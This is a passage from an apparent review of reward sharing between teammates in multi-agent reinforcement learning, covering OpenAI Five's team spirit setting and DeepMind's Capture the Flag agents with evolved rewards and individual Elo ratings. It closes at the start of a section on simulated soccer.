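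The heroes also received almost identical observations, because Dota 2 teammates share their view of the map. The observations differed in details such as how far each unit was from the hero in question. The machine learning researcher Irpan, commenting on the June 2018 announcement, had expected the agents to need some communication, at least a report of each other's actions. At first, Irpan found it remarkable that a single number was enough to produce teamwork. But every hero could already observe its teammates' positions, health and abilities in detail. If a teammate's magic energy fell and one of its spells became temporarily unavailable, the teammate had just cast that spell. Irpan found cooperation less surprising given so much shared information.

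OpenAI also said in its June announcement that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. Its network diagram dated 6 June (OpenAI, 2018) shows no connection between the five copies of the network. Two months later, OpenAI (2018) published an updated diagram that connects the copies, alongside *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, its report on a match against a team of strong human players. At each step, the network condensed each hero's observations into a list of 2,048 numbers. In the updated design, for each of the first 512 positions, every hero received the largest number that any of the five had at that position.

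Berner and colleagues describe the same operation, called pooling, in the final system, where it also covered a quarter of the list. They added it so that a hero could respond to the few things that only its teammates observed. Those included each teammate's previous action, so pooling could in principle pass on some of what Irpan had expected the agents to need. But pooling took place before the information reached each copy's memory, so the heroes did not directly share what they remembered from earlier in the match. The researchers did not test the system without the observations that differed between heroes, and say it may not have needed those observations.

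Some of the teamwork was scripted by hand rather than learned from reward. A program bought the heroes' items and controlled the courier, which carries items from the shop to the heroes. It also decided which heroes should buy items for the whole team, such as wards, which reveal part of the map. In human teams, the poorest players usually buy these items. The program assigned this job the same way, using the network's prediction of how each hero's wealth would rank within the team at the end of the match.

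At one stage the heroes learned to move down a single lane as a group of five and fight anyone they met. This earned more in the short term but gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes. OpenAI then randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes in training games and penalized it 0.15 points for every second it spent outside them. A hero therefore lost more reward from seven seconds in the wrong lane than from dying, which carried a 1-point penalty. The lane penalty was a Solo penalty, an individual reward that the designers added to make the group spread out. A later comparison found that the lane assignments had provided little benefit, and Berner and colleagues concluded that they may not have been necessary.

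## What OpenAI Five's tests and matches showed

Berner and colleagues published one direct test of team spirit, which compared short training runs with different settings. They counted how many updated versions of the network each run needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating, and compared that with a baseline run at a team spirit of 0.3. A run that needed half as many versions as the baseline had a speedup of 2.

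The run with a team spirit of 0 was the fastest to reach ratings below 125. Runs at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the run at 0.5 was the fastest to reach 150 and 175. Heroes that kept all their Solo rewards therefore learned fastest only until they could reliably beat the hand-written program, which had a rating of about 105.

These results support starting with little sharing and increasing it later, but not OpenAI's timing. Rerun stayed at 0.3 until its rating reached 210, even though 0.5 was already faster at a rating of 150 in the short runs.

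### How far the test can be trusted

Berner and colleagues' small experiments typically covered about a week of training, with batches of data one-eighth the size of Rerun's. The argument for low team spirit is that it reduces noise, which larger batches also do. Averaging over eight times as much independent data makes the random error in each training update about 2.8 times smaller, so more reward sharing should be workable in a full-scale run. The best team spirit settings in the short runs may therefore be too low for a run the size of Rerun.

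The differences between settings may also be partly due to luck. When OpenAI trained four runs with identical baseline settings, their ratings varied by about 2 points, and a 2-point lead corresponds to winning roughly 58% of games. If other settings vary as much, two runs would typically differ by almost 3 points by chance. OpenAI did not repeat the run for each setting. The steady shift from 0 towards 0.5 is more convincing than any single comparison, but each run's results at successive ratings are not independent, because a lucky start helps at all of them.

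The early lead of the run at 0 is also larger than the simple noise model in the previous section suggests. In that model, a hero at 0.3 needs only 2% more data than a hero at 0 to learn what benefits itself. Either noise from teammates slows learning more than the model predicts, or sharing slows beginners for some other reason, or the lead was partly luck.

Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to be best later in training because it matches the team's goal. They did not test this, and a rating of 175 is still early in training. They also don't report a comparison between raising team spirit during training and holding it constant at, say, 0.5. The ratings measure only how often a team wins, so we can't tell from them whether the faster runs cooperated more.

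### What Rerun adds

Rerun, which was trained much further than the short runs, won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 20 TrueSkill points, far more than the variation between identical small runs. But Rerun's team spirit never rose above 0.8, while OpenAI Five's had reached 1.

Full reward sharing was therefore not necessary to surpass the agent that beat the world champions. At a team spirit of 0.8, a hero still gets 2.25 times as much reward for gold it collects itself as for gold a teammate collects.

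The comparison doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1, because the two agents also differed in other ways. Rerun trained with the final network and game rules from the start, while OpenAI had modified the original agent more than twenty times as the network and rules changed. The original also finished with a longer horizon and a lower learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training). Berner and colleagues used the comparison mainly to judge the drawbacks of repeatedly modifying an agent instead of starting again.

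Rerun's history tells us slightly more about the effect of raising team spirit from 0.3. The increase began on day 13, and the researchers made no other planned change to the training settings until day 20. During that week, Rerun's rating rose from 210 to 232. But the rating was already rising before day 13, and no second copy stayed at 0.3 for comparison, so raising team spirit may have contributed a lot or nothing.

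The other two observations about team spirit are weaker. The researchers briefly tried choosing the setting at random for each game and then dropped the idea, but they give no ratings for the trial, so their decision is little evidence of which fixed setting works best.

Berner and colleagues suggest that full sharing protected the original agent from the trouble with Divine Rapier, but this is also hard to assess. Full sharing would make a hero's reward less dependent on which teammate picked up a dropped Rapier. It wouldn't help when an enemy picked it up, because the whole team would then suffer however reward was shared. The original agent had also trained for five months before OpenAI added the item, and OpenAI tried to introduce such changes gradually. Rerun had the item from the beginning. The original agent's greater skill or the more gradual introduction could explain the difference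 equally well.

### Teamwork from a reward for winning alone

Another experiment bears on team spirit, though it wasn't designed to test it. Berner and colleagues removed all the shaped rewards, leaving only the reward for winning or losing. They also lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour, so that the result could influence decisions made early in a match.

Winning is a Team event, so heroes rewarded only for winning in effect had fully shared reward from the first game, whatever the team spirit. They needed far more data than heroes with shaped rewards, but reached a rating of 155, well above the hand-written program. The researchers watched some of the games and judged that the heroes played less effectively early in a match but had learned to coordinate fights late in it.

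So heroes can learn some coordination without individual reward or a gradual increase in sharing. This run can't be used to measure how much full sharing slowed them down, because it also changed the rewarded events and the horizon. Much of the delay probably came from how rare the reward was. When OpenAI earlier rewarded only wins and losses in one-against-one Dota 2, where there are no teammates to share with, the agent also learned about ten times more slowly.

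### The account of stolen kills

On 25 June 2018, the day of OpenAI's announcement, Gershgorn reported that the bots stole kills until OpenAI turned up team spirit. The claim about stealing is in Gershgorn's own words. Brooke Chan, the OpenAI engineer quoted next, describes only the later improvement, when the bots began "caring more about team fighting, and saving one another".

OpenAI's announcement and The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, which also quotes Chan, both explain team spirit without mentioning stolen kills. Gershgorn may well have heard about the stealing from OpenAI's staff, but the later technical paper gives no measurements of it.

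Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave a similar description three weeks later in an interview for *Games Pushing AI to New Heights* (Brightman, 2018). He said that agents with a team spirit of 0 learn to be selfish, and that as the setting rises "we start to see them just like being these utterly selfless players". The first claim describes what the reward encourages, while the second is his impression of how the agents played. Brockman also told MIT Technology Review, for *A team of AI algorithms just crushed expert humans*, that coordination can emerge "very naturally out of the incentives".

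The commentator Blitz, who had played against the June 2018 system, likewise compared it to "five selfless players" in a remark that OpenAI published. Blitz's expert opinion is evidence of how well the finished team played together, but a match against that team can't show whether it played together better than one trained with less weight on team reward.

When OpenAI Five played humans, the bots used a policy they had already learned, and rewards were no longer changing it. The Verge's *AI bots trained for 180 years a day to beat humans* makes the same mistake about timing as Gershgorn, describing the bots as chasing kills at the start of each match and turning to shared objectives later.

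It is still plausible that raising team spirit reduced kill stealing, since it reduces what a hero gains by taking a kill from a teammate. But the heroes were also getting better at everything else as team spirit rose, so an observer who saw less stealing could not be sure why.

A fair test would compare runs that differed only in team spirit and count how often heroes took kills that a teammate could have taken. OpenAI's short runs with team spirit set to 0, 0.3 and 0.5 would have suited this test well, but the published results include only ratings and training speed.

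The heroes still fought together when they shared little of their reward. Berner and colleagues write that early in training, OpenAI Five, which started with reward sharing at 0.3, favoured large group fights over collecting resources for later. This often won matches in under 20 minutes but left the team unable to recover if it fell behind. These fights are poor evidence of selflessness, because a hero that cares mainly about its own reward can still benefit from joining a group, where it is safer and receives experience from nearby kills.

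### Did the heroes learn roles?

Balch's soccer robots were mechanically identical, so any division of work between them had to come from learning. But Dota 2 heroes have different abilities, so a team will divide some of the work whatever reward it is trained on. How the team distributes its gold is a better sign of learned roles, since teammates can compete for the same kills.

Human teams usually give low priority for gold to support heroes, which help stronger teammates. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that its agents instead gave support heroes a lot of gold and experience early in the match. The team reached its greatest strength sooner and could win fights before its opponents were ready. But as it improved, the agent that OpenAI trained from the end of that month began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do.

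The June and final systems both had schedules that ended in full sharing, so team spirit alone can't determine which heroes get the gold. Which heroes can use it best may depend on which ones are available and how well they play. The June system used only five heroes, compared with 17 for the final one.

The heroes' positions on the map are also hard to interpret. The habit of moving down one lane as a group of five came from an early system, since OpenAI had already introduced lane assignments by June 2018. That system's team spirit at the time is not on record. The later comparison, which found that lane assignments provided little benefit, measured ratings, not positions, so it doesn't show whether the heroes would have spread out without a penalty. In the final system, heroes moved between areas of the map much more often than human players do.

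Hand-written rules make it even harder to conclude that the heroes learned their roles. A program bought items and decided which of a hero's abilities to improve and in what order. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in April 2019, nadipity, a member of OpenAI's team, said that the developers tried different scripted purchases and compared win rates to see which suited the heroes. They also chose which heroes to add partly to balance the positions that human teams use.

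A script decided which heroes bought wards, which are items used for scouting, but the heroes learned where to place them. A player in the Reddit session asked why they sometimes put four wards in the same spot. Another OpenAI developer suggested that they were making room for more valuable items. If so, the heroes were getting rid of some of the scouting items that the script had made them buy.

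There is better evidence that the heroes divided the work within a particular attack. Berner and colleagues trained small additional networks to predict whether a hero would soon help destroy a given enemy building, based on the memory in that hero's copy of the main network. They then examined the first game against OG, the reigning world champions.

For several buildings, the predictions correctly had all five heroes taking part. For a few, they left out one or two heroes, who turned out to be busy elsewhere. In one attack, all five heroes converged on a tower, but enemy heroes arrived to defend it and most of the five chased them away. The predicted chance that those heroes would help destroy the tower then fell. Each hero's memory therefore contained information about its own part in an attack, which could change as the fight developed, unlike a role that lasts all match. The analysis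 did not compare agents with different levels of team spirit.

### Matches against humans

OpenAI Five's record against strong human teams improved sharply after August 2018. The table shows the matches that Berner and colleagues list and what they report about team spirit.

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost | Team spirit |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team of commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Between 0.3 and 1 |
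| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Between 0.3 and 1 |
| August 2018 | Pain Gaming | 0–1 | Between 0.3 and 1 |
| August 2018 | Team of Chinese former stars | 0–1 | Between 0.3 and 1 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Between 0.3 and 1 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 1 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 1 |
| April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 1 |

In August, OpenAI Five won three games and lost five. Its wins all took less than 25 minutes and its losses all took more than 35. This fits the description of a team that relied on early fights and could not recover from a bad start. It won all 12 of the later games in the table.

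The improvement can't be credited to full sharing with confidence, because too much else changed. At the end of August, OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory, which more than tripled the number of parameters. The agent also kept training. In *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions*, which announced the victory over OG, OpenAI (2019) attributed the difference from August mainly to eight times more training compute. The winning streak also began in October, when team spirit may not yet have reached 1.

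Two games against OG are also a small sample. A team with a 70% chance of winning each game would win both about half the time. Irpan (2019) quotes OG's N0tail as saying in an interview after the match that OG would "for sure" win at least one of five more games.

A few days later, from 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against the agent, which gave the public a chance to find weaknesses. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, sometimes before play had begun. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so at least one team beat the agent more than once.

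These games are strong evidence that the agent played well with the 17 heroes it supported. We can't tell from them what team spirit contributed, because every opponent faced an agent with the same training history. OpenAI could have used the public games to compare agents trained with different amounts of sharing, but it hadn't trained any others to that level.

### Matches alongside humans

OpenAI also let people play on the same side as its agents. At the event where OpenAI Five beat OG, the commentators Sheever and Blitz played against Capitalist and ODPixel, and the agents controlled the remaining heroes on both sides. Each side was an ad hoc team, meaning that its members had not trained together. The agents had trained only with copies of themselves, and OpenAI was surprised by how well they coped. It had considered such a match the previous August but assumed the agents would need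 special training.

People who played alongside the bots liked them as teammates. Sheever said that a hero called Viper "gave his life for me at some point", and OpenAI's testers reported feeling supported. In 2018, Brockman had described a similar reaction to The Verge, from a person who took the place of one of the bots for fun.

One might expect this from fully shared reward. In training, a hero that helped a teammate received a fifth of any Solo reward the teammate gained as a result, and the policy it learned could carry over to a teammate controlled by a person. But Sheever's example is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even at a team spirit of 1, the penalty for dying gives a hero no reason to die for just one teammate. Viper may have been protecting something more valuable, such as a lead in the fight, or may have misjudged the danger.

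OpenAI's announcement gives players' impressions but no win rates for the mixed teams. An agent that had learned to fight well and stay close to its teammates might have seemed supportive even if it had been trained with a lower weight on team reward. To test this, OpenAI would have needed to pair people with agents trained at several weights, without telling them which was which, and compare match results and players' opinions.

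## Capture the Flag agents with evolved rewards and individual ratings, 2018 to 2019

Jaderberg and colleagues used an evolutionary process to set the balance between individual and team reward in DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents, whereas OpenAI's researchers set team spirit by hand. Each agent had separate reward weights for its own actions and its teammate's, and population-based training (PBT) spread the reward weights of agents whose teams won more often.

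A player picks up the opposing team's flag by touching it and captures it by carrying it back to their own base. The capture counts only if the player's own flag is at that base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their base. A dropped flag returns to its base when a player from its team touches it.

The researchers trained 30 agents at once in two-against-two games on randomly generated maps. Each agent had its own network and saw only its own screen, so teammates shared much less than OpenAI's heroes did. Teammates could not send each other messages, and an agent's teammate changed from game to game. Each agent played about 450,000 five-minute games.

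### Learning from events, selecting for wins

Each agent had a table of weights that converted 13 kinds of game event into reward. Reinforcement learning adjusted the policy π_p of agent p to increase

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid w_p) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_{p,t})\Big]$$

where ρ_{p,t} is the event, if any, that the game registered for agent p at step t, w_p is the agent's table of weights, γ is the discount factor, and T is the length of a match, 4,500 steps. PBT adjusted the weights, together with learning settings φ_p such as the learning rate, to increase

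$$J_{\text{outer}}(w_p,\phi_p) = \mathbb{P}\big(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins} \mid p \text{ has learned from } w_p \text{ with settings } \phi_p\big)$$

Both objectives average over maps, teammates and opponents. Liu, Singh, Lewis and Qin posed this kind of problem in 2012, and here the designer's goal is winning.

The agents needed the inner objective because of the discount factor, γ. They made 15 decisions per second and γ was 0.99, so a reward 7 seconds away counted for about 35% of its value and a reward 30 seconds away for about 1%. At the start of a match, the final result therefore had almost no weight, and agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing.

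The internal reward therefore had to come from events an agent could bring about within seconds, but PBT evaluated agents on whole matches. If rewarding some event made agents win less often, agents with a lower weight on that event would tend to replace them, even though no agent could look that far ahead.

### A separate mix for each event

DeepMind adapted Quake III Arena, which has its own points system. Jaderberg and colleagues used these default points as a fixed reward for comparison agents.

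| Event | Points to the player responsible | Points to its teammate | Equivalent mixing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 6 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Picking up the opponents' flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returning the team's own flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tagging an opponent who has the flag | 2 | No such event | 0 |
| Tagging an opponent who doesn't have the flag | 1 | No such event | 0 |

The last column applies the mixing formula from the first section to a team of two, where a player keeps 1 − w/2 of each point and its teammate gets w/2. If an agent gets a points for its own event and b for the same event by its teammate, the equivalent mixing weight is therefore

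$$w = \frac{2b}{a+b}$$

For a capture, this is 10/11, or about 0.91. The default points share the reward for captures almost completely and share no other reward, whereas team spirit applied the same mixing weight to all of a hero's Solo events.

The other five events earn no points by default. Two of them, being tagged with the flag and being tagged without it, affect only the tagged agent. The other three occur when an opponent captures, picks up or returns a flag. The game registers these for both teammates, so any weight on them is a team penalty.

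A player that picks up a flag and brings it home earns 7 points by default, and its teammate earns 5. A player that tags an enemy flag carrier and returns the flag earns 3, and its teammate earns none. Neither player loses points when the opponents score, although a team can't score while its own flag is missing. A pair trained on these points would receive more reward for losing six captures to five than for winning one to none.

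The evolving agents started from random weights instead. The researchers set each weight to

$$w^{(i)} = \varepsilon\, p^{(i)}$$

where p is +1 for the eight events that help the team and −1 for the five that hurt it, and ε is a random number between 0.1 and 10. The formula leaves open whether each agent had one ε or a separate one for every event. With only one, every agent would have started out with equal rewards for its own captures and its teammate's.

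PBT changed the reward weights only by multiplying them, so they could grow or shrink but never change sign. An agent's reward for its teammate's captures could fall almost to zero but never become a penalty. The researchers had therefore built in some team reward from the start, and PBT adjusted only its size.

### Rating individuals from team results

PBT needs to know which agents are stronger, but only teams win matches. Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's Elo rating is the sum of its members' ratings. If the blue team's ratings add up to S_blue and the red team's to S_red, then

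$$\mathbb{P}(\text{blue beats red}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(S_{\text{blue}}-S_{\text{red}})/400}}$$

They chose the individual ratings that made the results of the training matches most likely under this formula, counting a draw as half a win. Because teammates kept changing, the results contained information about individuals. An agent's rating rose if its teams won more often than the other three players' ratings predicted.

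The rating doesn't depend on who scored. A defender that never touches the opponents' flag can have a high rating if its teams usually win. The rating resembles Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward because it estimates how much an agent's presence helps its team, averaged over many matches and partners.

To compare two agents, PBT used the formula to predict a match between two copies of one agent and two copies of the other. Suppose agent A has a rating of 1,100 and everyone else has 1,000. If A plays with one other agent, their team's ratings add up to 2,100 against the opponents' 2,000, and the formula gives them a 64% chance of winning. With two copies of A, the total rises to 2,200 and the chance to 76%.

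Those matches between copies never took place. For each training game, the researchers picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring those close to the first in strength. An agent that the first would beat 76% of the time was about 30% as likely to be picked as one that matched the first in strength. An agent never played alongside itself, but it could play alongside another agent that had recently copied it.

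### When agents copied each other

PBT periodically compared each agent with another from the population. If the difference was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one, and each copied reward weight or learning setting had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. One setting, which controlled the timing of part of the network, instead got a new random value. The agent then had to play 1,000 games before it could change its reward weights again.

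It is unclear how large the difference had to be. The 2018 paper gives the condition that an agent copies another if its estimated probability of beating that agent is below 70%. Taken literally, the weaker agent always meets this condition, because its chance of winning is below 50%. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey, repeats the 70% condition.

*Science* published a revised version of the paper in May 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum's report on it, *deep mind gets software agents to work together*, an agent copied another if its chances of winning were less than 70% *as high* as the other's. If the two agents' chances add up to 100%, that means a chance below 41%. A third possible rule is that the stronger agent needed a 70% chance of winning, which would be natural, but neither account describes it.

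| Interpretation | The weaker agent copies if its chance of winning is | Rating gap needed between the two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 wording, taken literally | Below 70% | Any gap |
| IEEE Spectrum's account of the *Science* version | Below 41% | More than 31 points |
| The stronger agent needs a 70% chance | 30% or less | At least 74 points |

A lower threshold makes agents copy more often, so the population loses variety faster. Jaderberg and colleagues list difficulty keeping the population diverse as a limitation of their method, so the choice of rule could have mattered. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) applies population-based training to policies that language models write as programs. It states its rule more plainly: a new policy joins the pool for evaluation once it wins 60% of games against the policies already there.

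### What the rating rewards

Adding up ratings assumes that an agent is equally valuable with every partner, which is questionable in a game where one player can attack while the other defends.

Suppose a population contains equal numbers of attackers and defenders, along with generalists that do some of both. An attacker paired with a defender beats two generalists 70% of the time. Two attackers or two defenders beat them only 30% of the time, because attackers leave their flag unguarded and defenders don't score. A specialist paired with a generalist beats them half the time.

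If partners are random, an attacker plays with other attackers about as often as with defenders. Its win rate against generalists then averages 50%, halfway between 30% and 70%. The same is true of a defender, so both specialists get the same rating as a generalist.

| Pair | Actual chance of beating two generalists | Chance predicted from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender | 70% | 50% |
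| Two attackers | 30% | 50% |
| Two defenders | 30% | 50% |

More games would not fix this, because no set of individual ratings fits all three results. If a generalist's rating is 0, an attacker and a defender who have a 70% chance of winning together must have ratings that add up to 147. But two attackers win 30% of their games, and so do two defenders, so an attacker and a defender must each be rated about −74, for a total of −147.

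PBT could even eliminate the best pair. If one generalist improves and its rating rises by 50 points, the ratings would give two copies of it a 64% chance of beating two attackers or two defenders. Each specialist's 36% chance would be low enough, under IEEE Spectrum's version of the rule, for it to copy the generalist. Yet if team strengths combine as in the Elo formula, an attacker and a defender together would still beat two of the improved generalists 57% of the time.

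The rating is biased against specialists only in some cases. If three-quarters of the specialists are attackers, and specialists partner only with one another, an attacker wins 40% of its games against generalists and a defender wins 60%. PBT would then favour defenders until the two were equally common. It would maintain a balance between the two jobs, but would give no credit for combining them well.

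An agent that watches its partner and takes whichever job is free would do better still, winning 70% of its games with either kind of specialist, so its rating would rise. PBT with changing partners therefore favours agents that adapt to their teammates over agents that always do one job. This suited Jaderberg and colleagues, who wanted agents that could play with anyone, but it made their method a poor way to produce fixed roles like those of Balch's soccer robots.

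Rating whole teams would show that attackers and defenders work well together. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) gives each team an Elo rating and finds that teams trained within a population usually do better than teams trained against themselves or against a hand-written opponent. But 30 agents can form 435 pairs, so rating every pair separately would take many more games.

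*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) instead rates whole populations, using 100 two-a-side matches between randomly drawn members of each. In the example, a population of attackers and defenders would still average 50% against a population of generalists. When Liu and colleagues adapted the individual rating method for football, they averaged teammates' ratings instead of summing them, which changes the scale but not the underlying assumption.

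### Which parts of the method helped

The finished agents, which Jaderberg and colleagues called For The Win (FTW), were much stronger than people. Wan (2019) gives their rating as 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. The researchers also trained versions without some of the components. Those that played against copies of themselves and learned from the default points stopped improving before reaching the level of strong human players.

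The clearest published comparison uses fetch, a version of Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent tried to capture as many flags as they could. Except where noted in the table, the agents had trained only on the full game.

| Agent | Trained with | Reward | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with fixed rewards | Copies of itself | Default points | 9 |
| Scripted bots | Not trained | None | 14 |
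| PBT with fixed rewards | Population of 30 | Default points | 14 |
| FTW with a simpler network | Population of 30 | Evolved weights | 23 |
| Full FTW | Population of 30 | Evolved weights | 37 |
| FTW with a simpler network, trained on fetch | Fetch games | 1 point for a pick-up or capture | 30 |
| Full FTW, trained on fetch | Fetch games | 1 point for a pick-up or capture | 44 |

Replacing fixed rewards with evolved ones, with no other change to the training setup, raised the score from 14 to 23. Switching to the full network, in which one part updated at every decision and another every 5 to 20 decisions, raised it to 37. The network therefore added more flags than the evolved rewards did, at least when the rewards were changed first. Jaderberg and colleagues did not test the full network with fixed rewards, so its benefit without evolved rewards is unknown.

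The gain from 14 to 23 can't be credited to a better balance between individual and team reward either. The evolved reward counts all 13 events, while the default points ignore seven of them, including a teammate's pick-ups and all the opponents' successes. Agents might have done just as well with sensible fixed weights on all 13. Having 30 agents with different rewards may also have given them more varied partners and opponents to learn from.

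Jaderberg and colleagues treat fetch as a test of cooperation in navigating an unfamiliar map, but it also measures how quickly each agent navigates alone. Two players gain most by alternating, so that one arrives at the far base just as the other brings a flag home. If players move at the same speed and only one flag is available at a time, perfect alternation doubles the score of a pair that always runs together. Full FTW scored 2.6 times as many flags as PBT with fixed rewards, so some of the improvement almost certainly came from better navigation. Single-player scores would have helped to separate the effects of navigation and cooperation, but the paper doesn't include any.

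### Following, camping and defending

To find out how the agents' play changed, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded pairs of identical agents in 1,000 games against scripted bots. They described every two-second clip by features such as which room the agent was in and whether it could see its teammate. A neural network compressed these descriptions, and a statistical method sorted them into 32 kinds of behaviour.

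The paper tracks three of these through training. Agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, a tactic known as base camping. Following a teammate became very common around the middle of training and then almost disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write in *Capture the Flag*, a later account on DeepMind's website, that agents stopped following each other as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. This is plausible, since two players in the same place can't guard one base and attack the other. But the recordings show how often an agent did each thing, not what its teammate was doing at the time, so two agents that each camp for a fifth of the match could be taking turns or camping in the same room together.

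Agents kept track of their teammates to some extent. Jaderberg and colleagues found a single neuron in the agent's network that was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information was already spread across the network after 45,000 games, and the specialized neuron appeared at around 200,000.

The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019) describes agents racing to the opponents' base when a teammate was about to capture a flag, because a new flag would appear there. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told the newspaper that the agents were not really collaborating, because they only responded to events in the game and didn't exchange messages. Max Jaderberg replied that an agent camping in the enemy base "is only possible if it is relying on its teammates".

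Jaderberg's point is correct but limited, because the camper usually has to wait for its teammate to bring the last flag home. Riedl's requirement seems too strict, as people can coordinate by watching each other without speaking. But camping doesn't have to result from team reward. An agent rewarded only for picking up flags would also benefit from waiting where the next one will appear, and the agents learned to camp when their own pick-ups had a large weight in their reward.

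Evolved rewards alone were not enough to produce camping. Jaderberg and colleagues saw it only in agents with the full two-speed network, not in agents with evolved rewards and a simpler network.

### What the published weights show

Jaderberg and colleagues published how three of the 13 weights evolved. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opposing team both roughly doubled.

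None of the three is a weight on a teammate's actions. The most useful number to compare with team spirit would be the ratio of the evolved reward for a teammate's capture to the evolved reward for the agent's own. That ratio would give the mixing weight that evolution reached for captures. Without it, there is no way to tell whether the agents ended up sharing reward more or less than the default points do.

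The published weights don't suggest a simple move from individual to team reward either. The lower weight on an agent's own pick-ups and the higher weight on the opponents' captures, which hurt both teammates, fit such a move, but the reward for tagging, an individual reward, also doubled.

The researchers note that home defence became more common as the penalty for opposing captures increased. The penalty gave both teammates a reason to defend, and a defender could also earn its own reward by tagging a flag carrier or returning a flag. Balch's soccer robots had no such opportunity under individual reward, and none became goalkeepers. But the agents were also becoming more skilful, and no one trained a population with the penalty held constant to see whether defence would have increased anyway.

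Chance may explain some of the changes in the weights. An agent could change its weights at most once every 1,000 games, so a weight that passed from agent to agent could go through about 450 rounds of possible changes. With a 5% chance of changing in each round, it would change about 22 times. If increases and decreases were equally likely and had no effect on winning, a given weight would at least double about 14% of the time, or roughly two weights out of 13. This estimate is high, since agents probably copied each other less often than the limit allowed. But agents copied a network and its reward weights together, so a weight could also spread because a strong agent happened to have it.

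### Playing with and against people

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agents with 40 people who had played first-person video games. After two practice games against bots, each person played seven games in randomly mixed teams of people and agents. The people couldn't communicate, and the researchers didn't tell them which players were agents. This was a better test of ad hoc teams than OpenAI's exhibition match, where the players knew which heroes were bots.

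On average, pairs of people captured 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of FTW agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only 5% of the time. The researchers suggest from this that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, including people.

That 5% is weak evidence of cooperation, because a team improves when a stronger player replaces a weaker one, even if the teammates ignore each other. With the ratings that Wan gives, the Elo formula predicts that a strong human and an agent would beat two agents 15% of the time, and an average human and an agent would do so 4% of the time. The researchers counted the top fifth of the players as strong, so the overall prediction is about 6%, close to the observed 5%. This calculation adds the teammates' ratings and makes no allowance for how well they play together. The check isn't independent,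 since the humans' ratings came from tournament results, but it gives no sign that people and agents worked together unusually well.

In a survey after the tournament, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. New Scientist reported that people preferred agents as teammates, and that mixed pairs did better than pairs of people. Wojciech Czarnecki, one of the researchers, suggested to the magazine that the agents may have been more goal-directed and cooperative. People may also just have liked having a skilled teammate. Every agent in the tournament had evolved rewards, so the survey can't show whether people would have liked agents with fixed rewards any less.

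The agents also reacted much faster than people. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their attempts succeeded, compared with 48% for people. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' tagging accuracy to 40%, the agents still won about 90% of games against scripted bots. People had some advantages, including a sharper picture and finer control, and were much better at tagging from a distance.

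For the *Science* version, the researchers trained new agents whose input was delayed by 267 milliseconds, which is similar to a human player's reaction time. Strong human players won 21% of games against them and intermediate players won 12%. In 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues reported that these agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and returned more flags, so their advantage must have come largely from something else, such as navigation, timing or teamwork. The researchers had published the 16-flag difference in 2018, before they reported on the delayed agents, although New Scientist mentions the delay just before that figure.

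Two professional game testers had more time to look for weaknesses. They played as a team against two of the original FTW agents and could talk to each other. After six hours on one complicated map that the agents had never trained on, the testers had learned to win consistently. They studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and told each other how to avoid those routes while carrying the flag.

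The researchers then gave the testers a new random map for each game. Even after 12 hours of practice in total, the testers won only 25% of these games and drew 6.3%. Their earlier success had depended on knowing the map in advance, but it also showed that the agents' teamwork was limited because they had stopped learning. The agents could respond to their teammate and opponents during a match, but they kept using the same routes after the testers had worked out how to beat them.

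## Two-a-side simulated soccer with evolving shaped rewards, 2019

Liu and colleagues applied DeepMind's method of evolving rewards, used in Capture the Flag, to soccer. They replaced the table of 13 game events with four rewards, each with its own discount factor. They report that the agents' rewards came to align more closely with the team's objective as training went on. OpenAI's researchers had made a similar change by hand when they raised the team spirit parameter.

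Each player has a round body, two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning so that an arm hits the ball. Players choose an action every 0.05 seconds, or up to 900 times in a 45-second match. They move through one another, so there are no fouls, and a ball that leaves the pitch comes back automatically. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) used a later version of the game in which the players had humanoid bodies.

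A player's observations include the position and velocity of the ball and of every other player, so unlike the Capture the Flag agents, it can always locate its teammate. The observations don't include the teammate's identity, which the player has to infer from the way the teammate plays.

### Thirty-two learners with individual ratings

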